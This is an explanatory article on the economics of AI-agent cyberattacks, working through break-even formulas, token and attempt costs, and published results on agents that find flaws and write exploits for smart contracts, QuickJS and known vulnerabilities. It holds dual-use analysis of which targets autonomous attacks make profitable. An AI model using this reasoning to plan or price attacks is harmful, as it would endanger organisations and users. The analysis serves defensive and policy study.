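# When autonomous AI attacks become profitable: the economics of the break-even point

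## Attacks as investments: the basic terms and a simple model of profit

An autonomous cyberattack is one in which an AI agent finds a weakness in a computer system and exploits it without a person directing each step. For a criminal who wants money, such an attack is an investment. The criminal pays for many attempts, most of which yield nothing, and hopes that the few successes bring in more than all the attempts cost. At the break-even point, revenue equals total cost. Security economists applied this reasoning to human attackers well before AI agents existed, largely to explain why so few internet users come to harm in any given year even though so many neglect basic precautions. They concluded that most attacks on most people would lose money. AI agents change this calculation because they change the cost of the labour an attack requires.

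### From a target to money in hand

According to *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016), a profitable attacker must choose whom to attack, get in, and turn the access into money. Suppose a gang chooses a mid-sized company that runs an old file-sharing program. The program contains a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do what its owner did not intend, such as run commands on the company's server. The gang needs an exploit, which is working code or a series of steps that takes advantage of the flaw.

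A vulnerability is a zero-day as long as no patch (a corrective update) exists for it, usually because the program's maker does not know about it. Once someone publishes the flaw, it becomes a known vulnerability, and attackers can still use it on every unpatched machine. Known vulnerabilities are generally much cheaper to use, because someone else has already found them and has often published an exploit.

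After breaking in, the gang still has to turn its access into money. It may use ransomware to encrypt the company's files and demand a ransom, or it may look for passwords. Stolen bank passwords are hard to turn into cash because, as Herley points out, banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud. Thieves therefore recruit "money mules", people who accept the reversible transfer and send the money on by an irreversible route, often without knowing they are helping a fraud. Each mule can handle only one or two transfers, so the supply of mules limits the business far more than the supply of passwords does.

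An AI agent can take over much of the human work in this sequence. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes a coding agent as a loop in which a language model trained to issue commands sends them to ordinary software, which carries them out and returns the results to the model. Providers charge for this work by the token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) quotes Anthropic's 2026 prices, which ranged from $1 per million tokens read by the small model Haiku 4.5 to $25 per million tokens written by the larger Opus 4.6.

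### A simple model of profit

The usual starting point for the economics of AI attacks is a one-line formula in Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and agents.) The attacker they have in mind is a capable crime group, technically skilled but short of both money and working hours. For this group:

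value of an attack = (profit per exploit × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

Profit per exploit here means what one compromised victim brings in on average. An attacker can increase total profit by earning more from each victim, reaching more victims, or spending less on the exploit.

The difficulty for human attackers is that this last cost does not fall in proportion to a program's number of users. Someone has to take apart and understand even a little-used program before finding a flaw in it. Popular programs are harder to break because others have tested them more, but the difference is limited. Carlini and colleagues argue that an exploit for a program with 10,000 users is probably much cheaper than one for a program with 10,000,000, but it is not a thousand times cheaper.

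To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an attacker earns an average of 25 cents per user, counting the many who pay nothing. Suppose also that a human team spends $500,000 on an exploit for the popular program and $25,000 on one for the small program.

| | Users | Income at $0.25 each | Cost of exploit | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular program, human team | 10,000,000 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | +$2,000,000 |
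| Small program, human team | 10,000 | $2,500 | $25,000 | −$22,500 |
| Small program, AI agent | 10,000 | $2,500 | $500 | +$2,000 |

The human team attacks the popular program and ignores the small one, although the small one is easier to break. Human attackers likewise ignore the long tail, the many programs and organisations that are each too small to be worth their time. Honest researchers have mostly stayed away too, because small projects rarely pay for reports of flaws and finding one earns little recognition. Carlini and colleagues conclude that the long tail probably holds many flaws that no human has looked for.

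The last row of the table assumes that an agent can do the work for $500. One small program then yields a profit of $2,000, which would hardly interest a gang, but a thousand of them yield as much as the popular program. The row overstates the attacker's profit because it also assumes that every search finds a flaw the agent can exploit. If the agent has to search five small programs to find each such flaw, the searches cost $2,500 and leave no profit.

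### Where the model comes from

Carlini and colleagues adapted their formula from Laszka, Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *On the Economics of Ransomware*, who modelled ransomware as a game between one attacker and two groups of organisations, for instance hospitals and universities. The attacker's expected profit in that game is

(expected number of victims who pay × r) − C_A × (a₁ + a₂) − C_D

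where r is the ransom, a₁ and a₂ are the effort spent on each group, C_A is the price of a unit of effort, and C_D is the fixed cost of developing the ransomware. An attacker who cannot make this positive stays out of the business and earns zero.

The older model also includes diminishing returns, which the one-line version leaves out and which matter for AI attacks. The chance that an organisation in group 1 falls victim is a₁ / (D + a₁ + a₂), where D is the basic difficulty of the attack and a₁ and a₂ are the attacker's effort against each group. If D is 10 and the attacker ignores group 2, ten units of effort compromise half of group 1, and doubling the effort raises the share only to two thirds. Cheaper labour lets an attacker put in more effort, but each extra victim takes more effort than the last.

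The other is the victim's choice. In the model, an organisation pays only if the ransom is no larger than the loss it would otherwise suffer from missing data, and better backups reduce that loss. Good backups therefore cut the attacker's income even though they don't prevent break-ins. Laszka and colleagues calculated that if enough organisations invested in backups, they could deter the attacker altogether. A fall in the price of effort weakens this deterrent because the attacker can then profit from smaller ransoms.

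### Attacks that scale and attacks that need effort per victim

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, had approached the same problem from the victims' side. His 2010 paper *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* separates scalable attacks, whose cost hardly depends on how many people they reach, from non-scalable ones, which take effort for each victim. Spam is scalable because doubling the number of recipients barely raises the sender's costs. A fraudster who studies one executive's habits before writing to them has to start again with the next executive, so the cost grows in proportion to the number of targets.

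In his later paper, Herley writes the attacker's condition as E{G} − C > 0, meaning that the average gain, counting failed attempts, must exceed the cost. Scalable attacks easily meet this condition even at tiny success rates. In a talk reported in Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, he described the resulting strategy as "you attack everyone as often as possible." An attacker who spends effort on each victim has to find people worth well above the average and leave everyone else alone. Because wealth is concentrated in few hands, this rules out nearly the whole population.

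Choosing those few is itself expensive. In Herley's example, an attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed, but only one target in 10,000 is worth attacking. The attacker must find a visible sign that is 500 times as common among the worthwhile targets as among the rest, and signs that good are rare. If an agent cuts the cost of an attempt a hundredfold while the takings stay the same, one success in 2,000 is enough, and the sign has to be only five times as common. Many more people then become worth attacking.

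### What cheap machine labour changes

AI's clearest effect is on the cost of finding flaws and building exploits, the last row of the table. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) also assumes that attackers are limited mainly by human labour, and argues that agents make the long tail of targets worth attacking even at low success rates.

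AI agents don't increase the number of potential victims in a single program with 10,000 users, but an attacker can run many copies of an agent at once and reach more victims in total by attacking many small programs.

Profit per exploit could rise as well. Ordinary ransomware treats every victim alike because nobody has time to look through a million hard drives. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to read each victim's files and identify what that person would pay most to protect. Until now, they argue, attackers could target many victims or tailor an attack to each one, but almost never both. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), which describes a laboratory prototype, extends the argument to smaller companies: average ransom payments had passed $2 million by 2025 as gangs concentrated on prominent victims, and a gang that needs fewer skilled people can afford to pursue smaller ransoms. This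 is probably the least certain of the three changes, because a bank can still reverse the transfer however quickly an agent reads the files.

Zhuo and colleagues overstate the case when they write that agents can probe thousands of targets "at almost no additional cost". The cost per target has fallen, but an agent still uses tokens on every target it examines, so doubling the number of targets roughly doubles the bill. In Herley's terms, the attack remains non-scalable. His reply to people who treated the cost of cybercrime as zero also applies here. If attacks cost nothing, criminals would attack every target continuously, and they do not.

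Failed exploits reduce an attack's income but not its costs, so an unreliable model cuts profit by a larger share than income. Suppose a tenth of attempted exploits fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist. For the agent in the table, income falls from $2,500 to $2,250 and profit from $2,000 to $1,750, a drop of an eighth. Carlini and colleagues reason that such an attack loses a tenth of its value, which is true of its income but not its profit. Near the break-even point, the same failure rate would wipe out the profit.

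### Possible, profitable, and more profitable than the alternative

Discussions of AI attacks often conflate three milestones: when an attack becomes possible, when it becomes profitable, and when it becomes more profitable than what attackers already do.

The gap between what attackers can do and what they can do profitably predates AI attacks. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of guessing bank passwords from the names of people's dogs. This occasionally opens an account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the accounts would yield. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2025 that their own AI attacks were in a similar position, since models could already carry them out and only the expense held criminals back. They also thought that models still trailed expert humans at finding flaws, but that judgment dated quickly. According to Pesoli and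 colleagues, Anthropic reported in 2026 that its model Mythos Preview had found thousands of candidate vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers, and Mozilla attributed 271 of the bugs it handled for Firefox 150 to the same model. An attacker would still have to turn such a bug into a working exploit and then make money from it.

A profitable attack may also attract nobody, because attackers already have one that works. For example, a gang might have an exploit that opens 400 of every 1,000 machines. A new exploit would open 450, but the old one already opens 380 of those. At $10 a machine, the new exploit is worth $4,500 to a newcomer but only $700 to the gang, which gains access to just 70 more machines. If the exploit costs $2,000 to build, the gang would lose money on it even though a newcomer would profit.

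*The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) builds a theory of mass attacks on this logic. In the model, an attacker delays paying the fixed cost of a new exploit until patching has reduced the returns from the old one. The paper tests this on two million attack signatures recorded by the security company Symantec, and cites earlier findings that the real risk from web attacks came from about 100 of the 50,000 vulnerabilities then listed in databases. An earlier version, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), found that attackers used an exploit for about two years before replacing it. Attackers still seem to reuse a few exploits. Pesoli and colleagues cite a count in which only about 1% of the vulnerabilities published in 2025 had confirmed attacks by the end of that year, and they note that stolen passwords or a deceptive email are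 often cheaper than any exploit.

Hughes and colleagues found a similar reluctance towards AI. They studied posts from underground forums up to late 2025 and found that AI had done little to disrupt the technical side of cybercrime, which already runs on old, ready-made scripts. Unskilled members had little use for AI coding tools when a script would do, and a new tool can easily cost more than a script that already works. The study covers the low-level underground but not organised crime groups or states, so it is weak evidence about the attackers most able to build such a system. It also predates the 2026 models.

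Attackers may not stay slow to adopt new exploits. Allodi and colleagues trace the delay to the high fixed cost of building exploits, and AI agents reduce that cost. If the new exploit in the example cost $500 instead of $2,000, the gang would adopt it too.

### Attackers outside the model

This section concerns people who attack for money. Carlini and colleagues set aside attackers driven by curiosity, such as the programmer who wrote the Morris worm, an early program that spread itself across the internet, and those driven by ideology, such as the hackers who in 1996 changed the US Justice Department's website to read "Department of Injustice". They also set aside attackers who want to disrupt a service, steal trade secrets or serve a state. Carlini and colleagues reasoned in 2025 that states already had the resources they needed and would gain little from the models available then.

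Many of these attackers need only access. Herley observes that someone who wants a celebrity's password or a defaced web page succeeds by getting in, without having to negotiate a ransom or recruit a money mule. Cheaper attempts still help these attackers, because a fixed budget then covers more targets, but they may attack long before doing so would be profitable.

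## The break-even equation, worked through

Carlini and colleagues' one-line formula has no term for failed attempts. Herley's condition includes them but uses a single number for the average gain. If we split that number into the probabilities and payments behind it, we can calculate how valuable a target has to be for an attack to break even.

### From one attempt to an expected profit

The attempt cost, c, is everything an attacker spends on running an agent once against one target. The attacker pays c whatever happens, but earns money only if three things go right:

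- The target holds a flaw worth exploiting. The share of targets that do is the incidence, ρ.
- The agent turns the flaw into a working exploit. The chance of this is the success rate, S.
- The flaw is still open when the agent finishes, and no rival has used it. The chance of this is w.

Multiplied together, ρ·S·w is the share of attempts that end in a usable break-in.

A successful attack has a value, V, such as the ransom demanded or the money in an account. The attacker ends up with only a share of it, m, which is an average that also covers victims who never pay. Each success also brings costs of its own, k, for work such as negotiating and laundering. The expected profit per target is therefore

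ρ · S · w · (m · V − k) − c

Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker runs an agent against 100,000 targets at $3 each, which costs $300,000. If ρ is 0.2%, 200 of the targets have a suitable flaw. If S is 50%, the agent writes working exploits for 100 of them, and if w is also 50%, 50 of those targets are still open when it finishes. Each is worth $16,000. The attacker keeps half of that and spends $2,000 collecting it, which leaves $6,000 per victim. The 50 victims therefore bring in $300,000, and the attacker breaks even.

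To find the break-even value in general, set the expected profit to zero and solve for V:

ρ · S · w · (m · V − k) = c

m · V − k = c / (ρ · S · w)

V* = (k + c / (ρ · S · w)) / m

The term c / (ρ·S·w) is the search cost per usable break-in. In the example it is $6,000, because the attacker makes 2,000 attempts, at $3 each, for every usable break-in. Adding k gives $8,000, and dividing by m doubles that to $16,000.

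Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, derived a simpler version for fraud. If an attack costs C and a viable victim yields a net gain of G, attacking everyone is profitable only when the share of viable victims exceeds C / (G + C). If 1% of people are viable, the net gain has to be 99 times the cost to break even. The general formula gives the same answer when m is 1 and k is zero. It requires a value of 100 times the cost, which leaves a net gain of 99 times the cost after subtracting the cost of the successful attack.

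V has to be the average over successful attacks, which may differ a lot from the average over all targets. Suppose half the targets are worth $31,000 and nobody can break into them, while the other half are worth $1,000 and yield a usable break-in once in 1,000 attempts. The average target is worth $16,000 and the average chance is 0.05%, exactly as in the example. Yet this attacker loses the full $3 on every attempt, because collecting $500 from a successful break-in would cost $2,000. Rich targets probably have better defences on the whole, so an attacker who multiplies the two averages will tend to overestimate the profit.

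### Fixed costs and costs that depend on success

An attacker also spends some money before the first attempt, for instance on building the agent. If this fixed cost is F and the attacker tries N targets, every target carries an extra F/N:

V* = (k + (c + F/N) / (ρ · S · w)) / m

In the example, an outlay of $30,000 spread over 10,000 targets adds $3 to each attempt and raises the break-even value from $16,000 to $28,000. Spread over a million targets, it adds three cents and raises the break-even value to $16,120. An attacker with few targets therefore has good reason to rent tools instead of building them.

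*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates that buying an exploit costs a ransomware gang perhaps $10,000 to $50,000, depending on how new and reliable it is, and cites an older exploit kit that rented for $1,500 a year. Most gang members also expect payment whether or not any victim pays. The main cost that depends on success is the ransomware provider's cut, about 20% of each ransom paid.

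A percentage cut of this kind belongs in m, while a flat fee belongs in k, and the two affect small targets differently. If m falls from 1 to 0.8, the break-even value rises by a quarter, but the provider takes little from a small ransom. A flat fee of $2,000 barely matters to a gang that collects $2 million, but it makes any victim who would pay less than $2,000 unprofitable.

### The published version and the $6,000 figure

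Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, used a formula of nearly the same form. They built A1, an agent that searches for flaws in smart contracts (programs on a blockchain that hold and move money) and writes exploits for them. In the version of January 2026, the expected profit per contract is

ρ · P(τ ≤ W − d) · S · R̄ − C̄

Here W is the attack window, d is the delay before the agent starts and τ is its running time, so P(τ ≤ W − d) is the chance that the agent finishes before the window closes. This probability is w in the general formula. R̄ is average revenue, capped at $20,000. C̄ is a deliberately high estimate of the cost of one analysis: the 95th-percentile cost of a run plus $3 for overheads. The formula omits m and k, which is more reasonable for smart contracts than for most targets because the exploit itself moves the money.

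Gervais and Zhou estimated the attack windows from past thefts, on the assumption that only defenders had A1. They point out that attackers with the same tool would behave differently and make the historical data useless. For that situation they have a second model, in which an attacker and a defender race to scan each new contract with the same tool at the same cost, and each wins half the time. The attacker's expected profit is then ρV/2 − c, which gives

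V* = 2c / ρ

With c at $3 and ρ at 0.1%, the attacker's break-even value is $6,000. The attacker scans an average of 1,000 contracts, for $3,000, to find one with a flaw, and has to do this twice on average because the defender finds the flaw first half the time. A defender who earns a 10% bounty would need a flaw worth $60,000 to break even. The attacker's break-even value is inversely proportional to ρ, so it rises to $60,000 when ρ is 0.01% and $600,000 when ρ is 0.001%.

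The race model is the general formula with S = 1, w = 1/2, m = 1 and k = 0. Setting S = 1 assumes that the agent always succeeds, which is generous, since the best model tested, OpenAI's o3-pro, succeeded in 54% of its runs. The defender's agent would fail just as often, so the attacker's chance of winning depends on whether the two agents fail on the same contracts. If they fail independently, the attacker wins whenever only the attacker's agent succeeds, and half the time when both do. The attacker then wins 39.5% of flawed contracts, and the break-even value is about $7,600. If both agents fail on the same contracts, which seems likely when they are identical, the attacker wins only 27% and the break-even value is about $11,100.

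The $3 also looks low. Gervais and Zhou say that 95% of o3-pro runs cost less than this, but they also report an average of $3.59 per run. At $3.59 the break-even value is $7,180, and adding the $3 of overheads from their other formula raises it to $13,180. The $6,000 is therefore best treated as a rough low estimate for one kind of target at mid-2025 prices.

### Why cheaper attempts matter less and less

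In the invented example, ρ·S·w is 0.05% and the search cost per usable break-in is $6,000, both the same as in the race model. The break-even value is $16,000 instead of $6,000 only because the attacker keeps half the value and spends $2,000 collecting it. Cheaper tokens would not change the share the attacker keeps or the collection cost.

The table shows what happens as attempts get cheaper while everything else stays fixed. The last column repeats the calculation for an attacker who has also halved k.

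| Attempt cost (c) | Search cost per usable break-in | Break-even value, k = $2,000 | Break-even value, k = $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $6,000 | $16,000 | $14,000 |
| $0.30 | $600 | $5,200 | $3,200 |
| $0.03 | $60 | $4,120 | $2,120 |
| $0 | $0 | $4,000 | $2,000 |

The first tenfold fall in the price of an attempt lowers the break-even value by $10,800, and the next lowers it by only $1,080. The break-even value can't fall below k/m, which is $4,000 here, however cheap attempts become. Halving k lowers the break-even value by an eighth when an attempt costs $3, and by almost half when it costs three cents. At three cents, an attacker would therefore gain more from a cheaper way to launder money than from a cheaper model.

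If agents take over the negotiating, k will fall along with c, which will lower the floor. If banks and exchanges get better at freezing stolen money, m will fall and the floor will rise. Herley mentions reports of stolen bank credentials selling for fractions of a penny on the dollar, which would put m below 0.01. Even with k at zero, an attacker with the example's $6,000 search cost would then need accounts worth more than $600,000.

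The table doesn't show that falling prices per attempt continue to make better-protected targets profitable even when they have almost stopped doing so for smaller targets. An attacker who pays three cents per attempt can break even on $16,000 targets where usable break-ins are a hundred times rarer, at one in 200,000 attempts.

### Luck and working capital

The break-even value is an average over many attempts, and an attacker may run out of money before the first success. If each attempt succeeds with probability h, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ. If the hit rate is 0.1% and every hit is usable, the first success takes 1,000 attempts on average, but a 95% chance of at least one success requires about 3,000. At $3 per attempt, a success costs $3,000 on average, but the attacker needs about $9,000 to have a 95% chance of getting one.

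Herley's 2012 paper gives a harsher example, from a time when each attack needed human labour. An attacker pays $20 per attempt, and each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. After 1,000 attempts, the attacker has spent $20,000 and still has a 36.8% chance of having found no victim. An attacker who starts with $10,000 can afford only 500 attempts and has about a 60% chance of going broke before the first success. At $3 per attempt, the same $10,000 buys 3,333 attempts, and the chance of going broke falls to under 4%. Cheaper attempts therefore let in attackers with little capital, even near the floor. In the example with a 0.05% chance of success, cutting the cost of an attempt from 30 cents to 3 cents hardly changes the break-even value, but it reduces the money needed for a 95% chance of at least one success from about $1,800 to $180.

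An attacker on a losing run also cannot reliably tell whether he has bad luck or a bad plan. A thousand failures in a row happen 37% of the time when the true hit rate is 0.1%, and 90% of the time when it is 0.01%. Criminals rarely share their results, so each has to learn the rate at his own expense, and the errors in his estimates multiply. Herley considered an attacker who thinks victims are ten times as common as they are, overestimates the ratio of gain to cost fivefold, and believes he can pick out victims with 99% accuracy when the true figure is 90%. His actual return is nearly 7,000 times smaller than he expected.

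Very uneven payouts make this worse. Gervais and Zhou took the best result for each of the 26 contracts A1 broke, and these exploits were worth $9.33 million in total. A single contract, Uranium, accounted for $8.59 million of that. The average is about $359,000, but the median is only about $6,300, and without Uranium the average falls to $29,000. An attacker who planned around $359,000 per success would be relying on a payout like Uranium's, which occurred once in 26 successes, and would have a 36% chance of missing it in another 26. Gervais and Zhou presumably capped revenue at $20,000 in their profit formula for this reason. Capping each of the 26 payouts at that level lowers the average to about $9,100, which covers a break-even value of $6,000 but not one of $16,000.

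Some people will attack at a loss. In *A Profitless Endeavor*, Herley and Florêncio (2008) compare phishing (tricking people into handing over passwords) to a gold rush, where prospectors hope for the best return but most get the average one. They list gambling and poor information among the reasons people stay in a trade that pays less than they could earn elsewhere. A few well-publicised fortunes could attract attackers to AI tools before the average attack makes money.

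### How much blocking makes an attack unprofitable

Defenders can make the same calculation from their side. Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues (2026), in *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics*, model an attack that costs c_a, brings a benefit b_a if it works, and fails with probability p_d because a defender blocks it. The attacker's expected payoff is b_a(1 − p_d) − c_a, which is negative when

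p_d > 1 − c_a / b_a

In one simulation, an attack costs 45% of what it brings in if it succeeds, so defenders need to block more than 55% of attacks to make attacking unprofitable. They block 50%, so attacking remains the dominant strategy.

Bashir and colleagues assume that an attack on an undefended target always works. For an AI agent that usually finds nothing, the benefit has to be the average over all attempts, ρ·S·w·(m·V − k). If the targets in the invented example are instead worth $40,000, each usable break-in brings in $18,000 after costs, or an average of $9 per attempt. At $3 an attempt, defenders make the attack unprofitable by blocking just over two thirds of the break-ins that would otherwise succeed. At 30 cents they have to block 97%, and at three cents 99.7%. Each time the cost of an attempt falls tenfold, defenders of these targets can let through only a tenth as many attacks.

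These percentages are averages across all the targets the attacker tries. If half of the $40,000 targets have no defence and the attacker can't tell which, even perfect defences on the rest block only half of the attacks. The undefended half keeps the attack profitable at $3 an attempt.

Defences that fall short of the threshold can still reduce the number of attacks. Varshney and Wu (2026), in *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture*, model an attacker on a mobile network who chooses how much effort to make. In their main example, they assume that the attacker's costs rise with the square of the effort, so each extra unit costs more than the last. If a defender halves the yield per unit of effort, the attacker makes half as much effort and a quarter of the profit. This cost assumption fits a gang that soon uses up its easiest targets better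 than one with millions of similar targets, for which the cost per attempt stays about the same.

### What happens when more attackers arrive

So far the attacker has faced at most one rival. If AI attacks made good profits, others would copy them. Herley and Florêncio borrowed a model of this process from the economics of fishing, where anyone can take a boat out and every fish caught leaves one fewer for everyone else. People keep taking up phishing as long as the average phisher earns more than he could elsewhere. They stop when his revenue has fallen to the level of his costs, including the wages he could have earned in another job. At that point, the total amount phishers steal equals their total costs.

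Cheaper attacks then lead to more attacks but not necessarily more stolen money. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an attempt earns $10 on average when there are almost no attacks, and $1 less for every 1,000 attempts.

| Cost per attempt | Attempts when entry stops | Takings per attempt | Total takings |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 4,000 | $6 | $24,000 |
| $3 | 7,000 | $3 | $21,000 |
| $1 | 9,000 | $1 | $9,000 |

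Attempts more than double between the first row and the last, while total takings fall by more than half. Herley and Florêncio concluded that a rising volume of phishing was a sign of poor returns, but this holds only once attackers are overfishing. Before that point, a fall in cost can increase total takings. In the table's example, a fall from $9 to $5 would raise them from $9,000 to $25,000. AI attacks on neglected software may well be at this early stage. Early entrants can also do well for a while. Herley and Florêncio cite English privateers, who made unusually high profits from raiding Spanish and French ships after 1625, until competition eliminated those profits within four years.

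New attackers affect the break-even formula mainly by lowering w and V. When more agents are searching, someone else is more likely to have already used a flaw, which lowers w. The remaining victims also have less to take or have become more careful, which lowers V. If n equally fast attackers all find the same flaws, each gets there first one time in n, so w is 1/n. With two such attackers, an attempt cost of $3 and a hit rate of 0.1%, the break-even value is $16,000, as before. Cutting the attempt cost to $0.30 reduces it to $5,200. If the lower cost attracts eighteen more attackers, the break-even value returns to $16,000 for each of the twenty, and V has probably fallen as well.

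It is unclear whether agents find the same flaws. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) quotes Linus Torvalds, the creator of the Linux kernel, complaining of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools." Bagnall's *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) quotes a message in which Clemens Lang likewise reported that independent groups using language models were submitting the same flaw during the embargo, the period when developers keep a reported flaw secret while they prepare a patch.

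A test by the security company Echo suggests the opposite. Echo had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 search the same three open-source projects, and together they found 121 distinct potential issues, according to *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026). Only one issue appeared in all three models' results, 20 appeared in two models' results, and 100 appeared in only one model's results.

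The overlap is larger for a single attacker. The three models made 143 finds, counting an issue once for each model that found it, and 43 of those (30%) were issues that another model also found. If three attackers each ran one of the models and chance decided who reached each shared issue first, each attacker would be first to about 85% of its finds. With c at $3, a hit rate of 0.1% and the same k and m as before, the break-even value would be about $11,100, compared with $22,000 if all three found exactly the same flaws.

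Torvalds was describing people who use the same tools on one of the most closely studied programs in the world, which probably explains much of the difference. Echo's issues were only potential ones, and fewer of them may lead to working exploits. But if the pattern holds, an attacker who has an unusual model or searches programs that others ignore faces much less competition than the fishing comparison suggests.

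## What one attempt costs: token prices, model efficiency and other expenses

Most of the examples so far put the cost of an attempt, c, at $3. Published measurements run from well under a dollar to about $1,000, partly because they count different things. In full, the cost is

c = (tokens used × average price per token) + tools and machines + human checking

### The parts of the bill

The average price of a token is usually far below the list price for text that a model writes. An agent sends its growing record of the task back to the model at every step, so most of its tokens are text the model has already processed, for which providers generally charge less. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts a run of 100 million tokens at about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, or 85 cents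 per million, although Anthropic charged $25 per million for the text Opus wrote. The same run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the maker's supervision.

Tools and machines are often cheap, but not always. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, tested agents on attack and defence exercises and recorded what each one spent. In the defence exercises, a web search cost half a cent, while the ownership history of an internet domain cost $1.29. The study counted programs that the agent ran itself as free and left servers, storage and human reviewers' time out of its totals.

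Human checking is necessary because agents report flaws that don't exist. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, an agent system called ARTEMIS searched a university network of about 8,000 computers and found nine genuine vulnerabilities, but only 82% of its reports were valid. Suppose a person paid $60 an hour needs five minutes to check a report. Checking every attempt would add $5 to c, probably more than the tokens cost. If the agent reports success once in 100 attempts, checking only those reports would add five cents.

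A program can do most of this checking for exploits by running the exploit and testing whether something happened that the software should have prevented. The security researcher Sean Heelan considers this a main reason exploit writing suits AI agents so well.

### Why a fixed ability gets cheaper while the best models stay expensive

The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in February 2026 that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. Its *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, equivalent to fivefold over a year.

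Better chips account for a modest part of this. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computing power that a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If cost falls fivefold in a year, other causes must account for the remaining factor of more than three. These include training small models to imitate large ones, teaching models to reason in fewer words, and writing software that gets more out of each chip. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power could do about 1.8 times as much agent work.

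The newest models have not followed this trend. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) found that token prices from 2020 to 2026 halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class. Flagship prices showed hardly any trend, because models that reason at length before answering cost on average 31.5 times as much as those that don't. In May, the investor Tunguz (2026) found that Google's prices were tripling each year, OpenAI's flagship prices had fallen and then risen again, and Anthropic's had held steady or, for its most powerful models, fallen.

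New abilities tend to be expensive when they first appear. Epoch AI explains that recent training methods let models solve harder tasks largely by making good use of longer outputs, which add to the cost of every run. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) likewise found that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models.

An attack that last year's models could already carry out quickly becomes cheap, while one that needs the newest model may cost about as much as the hardest attacks did a year ago. In Epoch AI's illustration, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it costs $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years, if the fastest estimate holds. Costs may fall more slowly for hacking, because real targets are less predictable than benchmark questions, and Epoch AI warns that small models trained by imitation are more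 brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks.

### What the published measurements count

The cost fell even faster in a test of a single flaw over several months. In Xint's *The falling cost of a hack*, published in November 2026, researchers asked publicly available models to find a critical zero-day in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. At first the best model ran for 25 hours at a cost of $350 without finding it. Later a model found it for $43, and then one found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. Xint gives the time between the failure and the cheapest success as eight months in one place and as May to September in another, but either way the cost fell much faster than tenfold a year.

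Xint sells AI tools for finding vulnerabilities, and it chose code it knew contained a critical flaw. An attacker would also have to search code that contains none. The $4.24 covers finding the flaw but not developing an exploit. It is also the cost for the most successful of seven models, and an attacker who didn't know which one to use might pay for several.

*On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, January 2026) describes giving agents a zero-day in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code, and asking them to write exploits against various defences. Agents based on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 produced more than 40 different exploits in six scenarios. GPT-5.2 solved all six and Opus 4.5 solved four. A limit of 30 million tokens per run, about $30 with Opus, was enough for everything except the hardest task. GPT-5.2 solved that one in just over three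 hours for about $50, but Heelan had four agents working on it at once and puts the true cost closer to $150.

These figures exclude the search for the flaw, which Heelan had done with an earlier agent. QuickJS is also at least ten times simpler than the equivalent parts of Chrome and Firefox, and the agents worked on a private copy where they could fail any number of times.

Known vulnerabilities cost even less to exploit. *The $3 Exploit*, a July 2026 press release from Quantro Security, reports that agents wrote working exploits for 2,183 of the 3,029 published flaws they were given, or 72%. The median exploit took 11 minutes, 308,000 tokens and $2.83. Quantro sells vulnerability management, and Loginsoft, which checked the results, also supplied data for the study.

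The $2.83 is the median for successes, so it excludes the 846 failures. If every attempt cost $2.83, whether or not it succeeded, the cost per working exploit would be $3.93. Failures may well cost more than successes, since an agent may use its whole budget before failing but can stop as soon as it succeeds. If each failure cost ten times as much as a success, the cost per working exploit would be about $13.80. A few very expensive successes would also raise the average without changing the median.

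An exploit for a published flaw also works on many machines. If the $2.83 is spread over 1,000 unpatched servers, it comes to less than a third of a cent per server, and most of c is then the cost of finding and reaching those servers. Quantro therefore measured part of the fixed cost F in the break-even formula.

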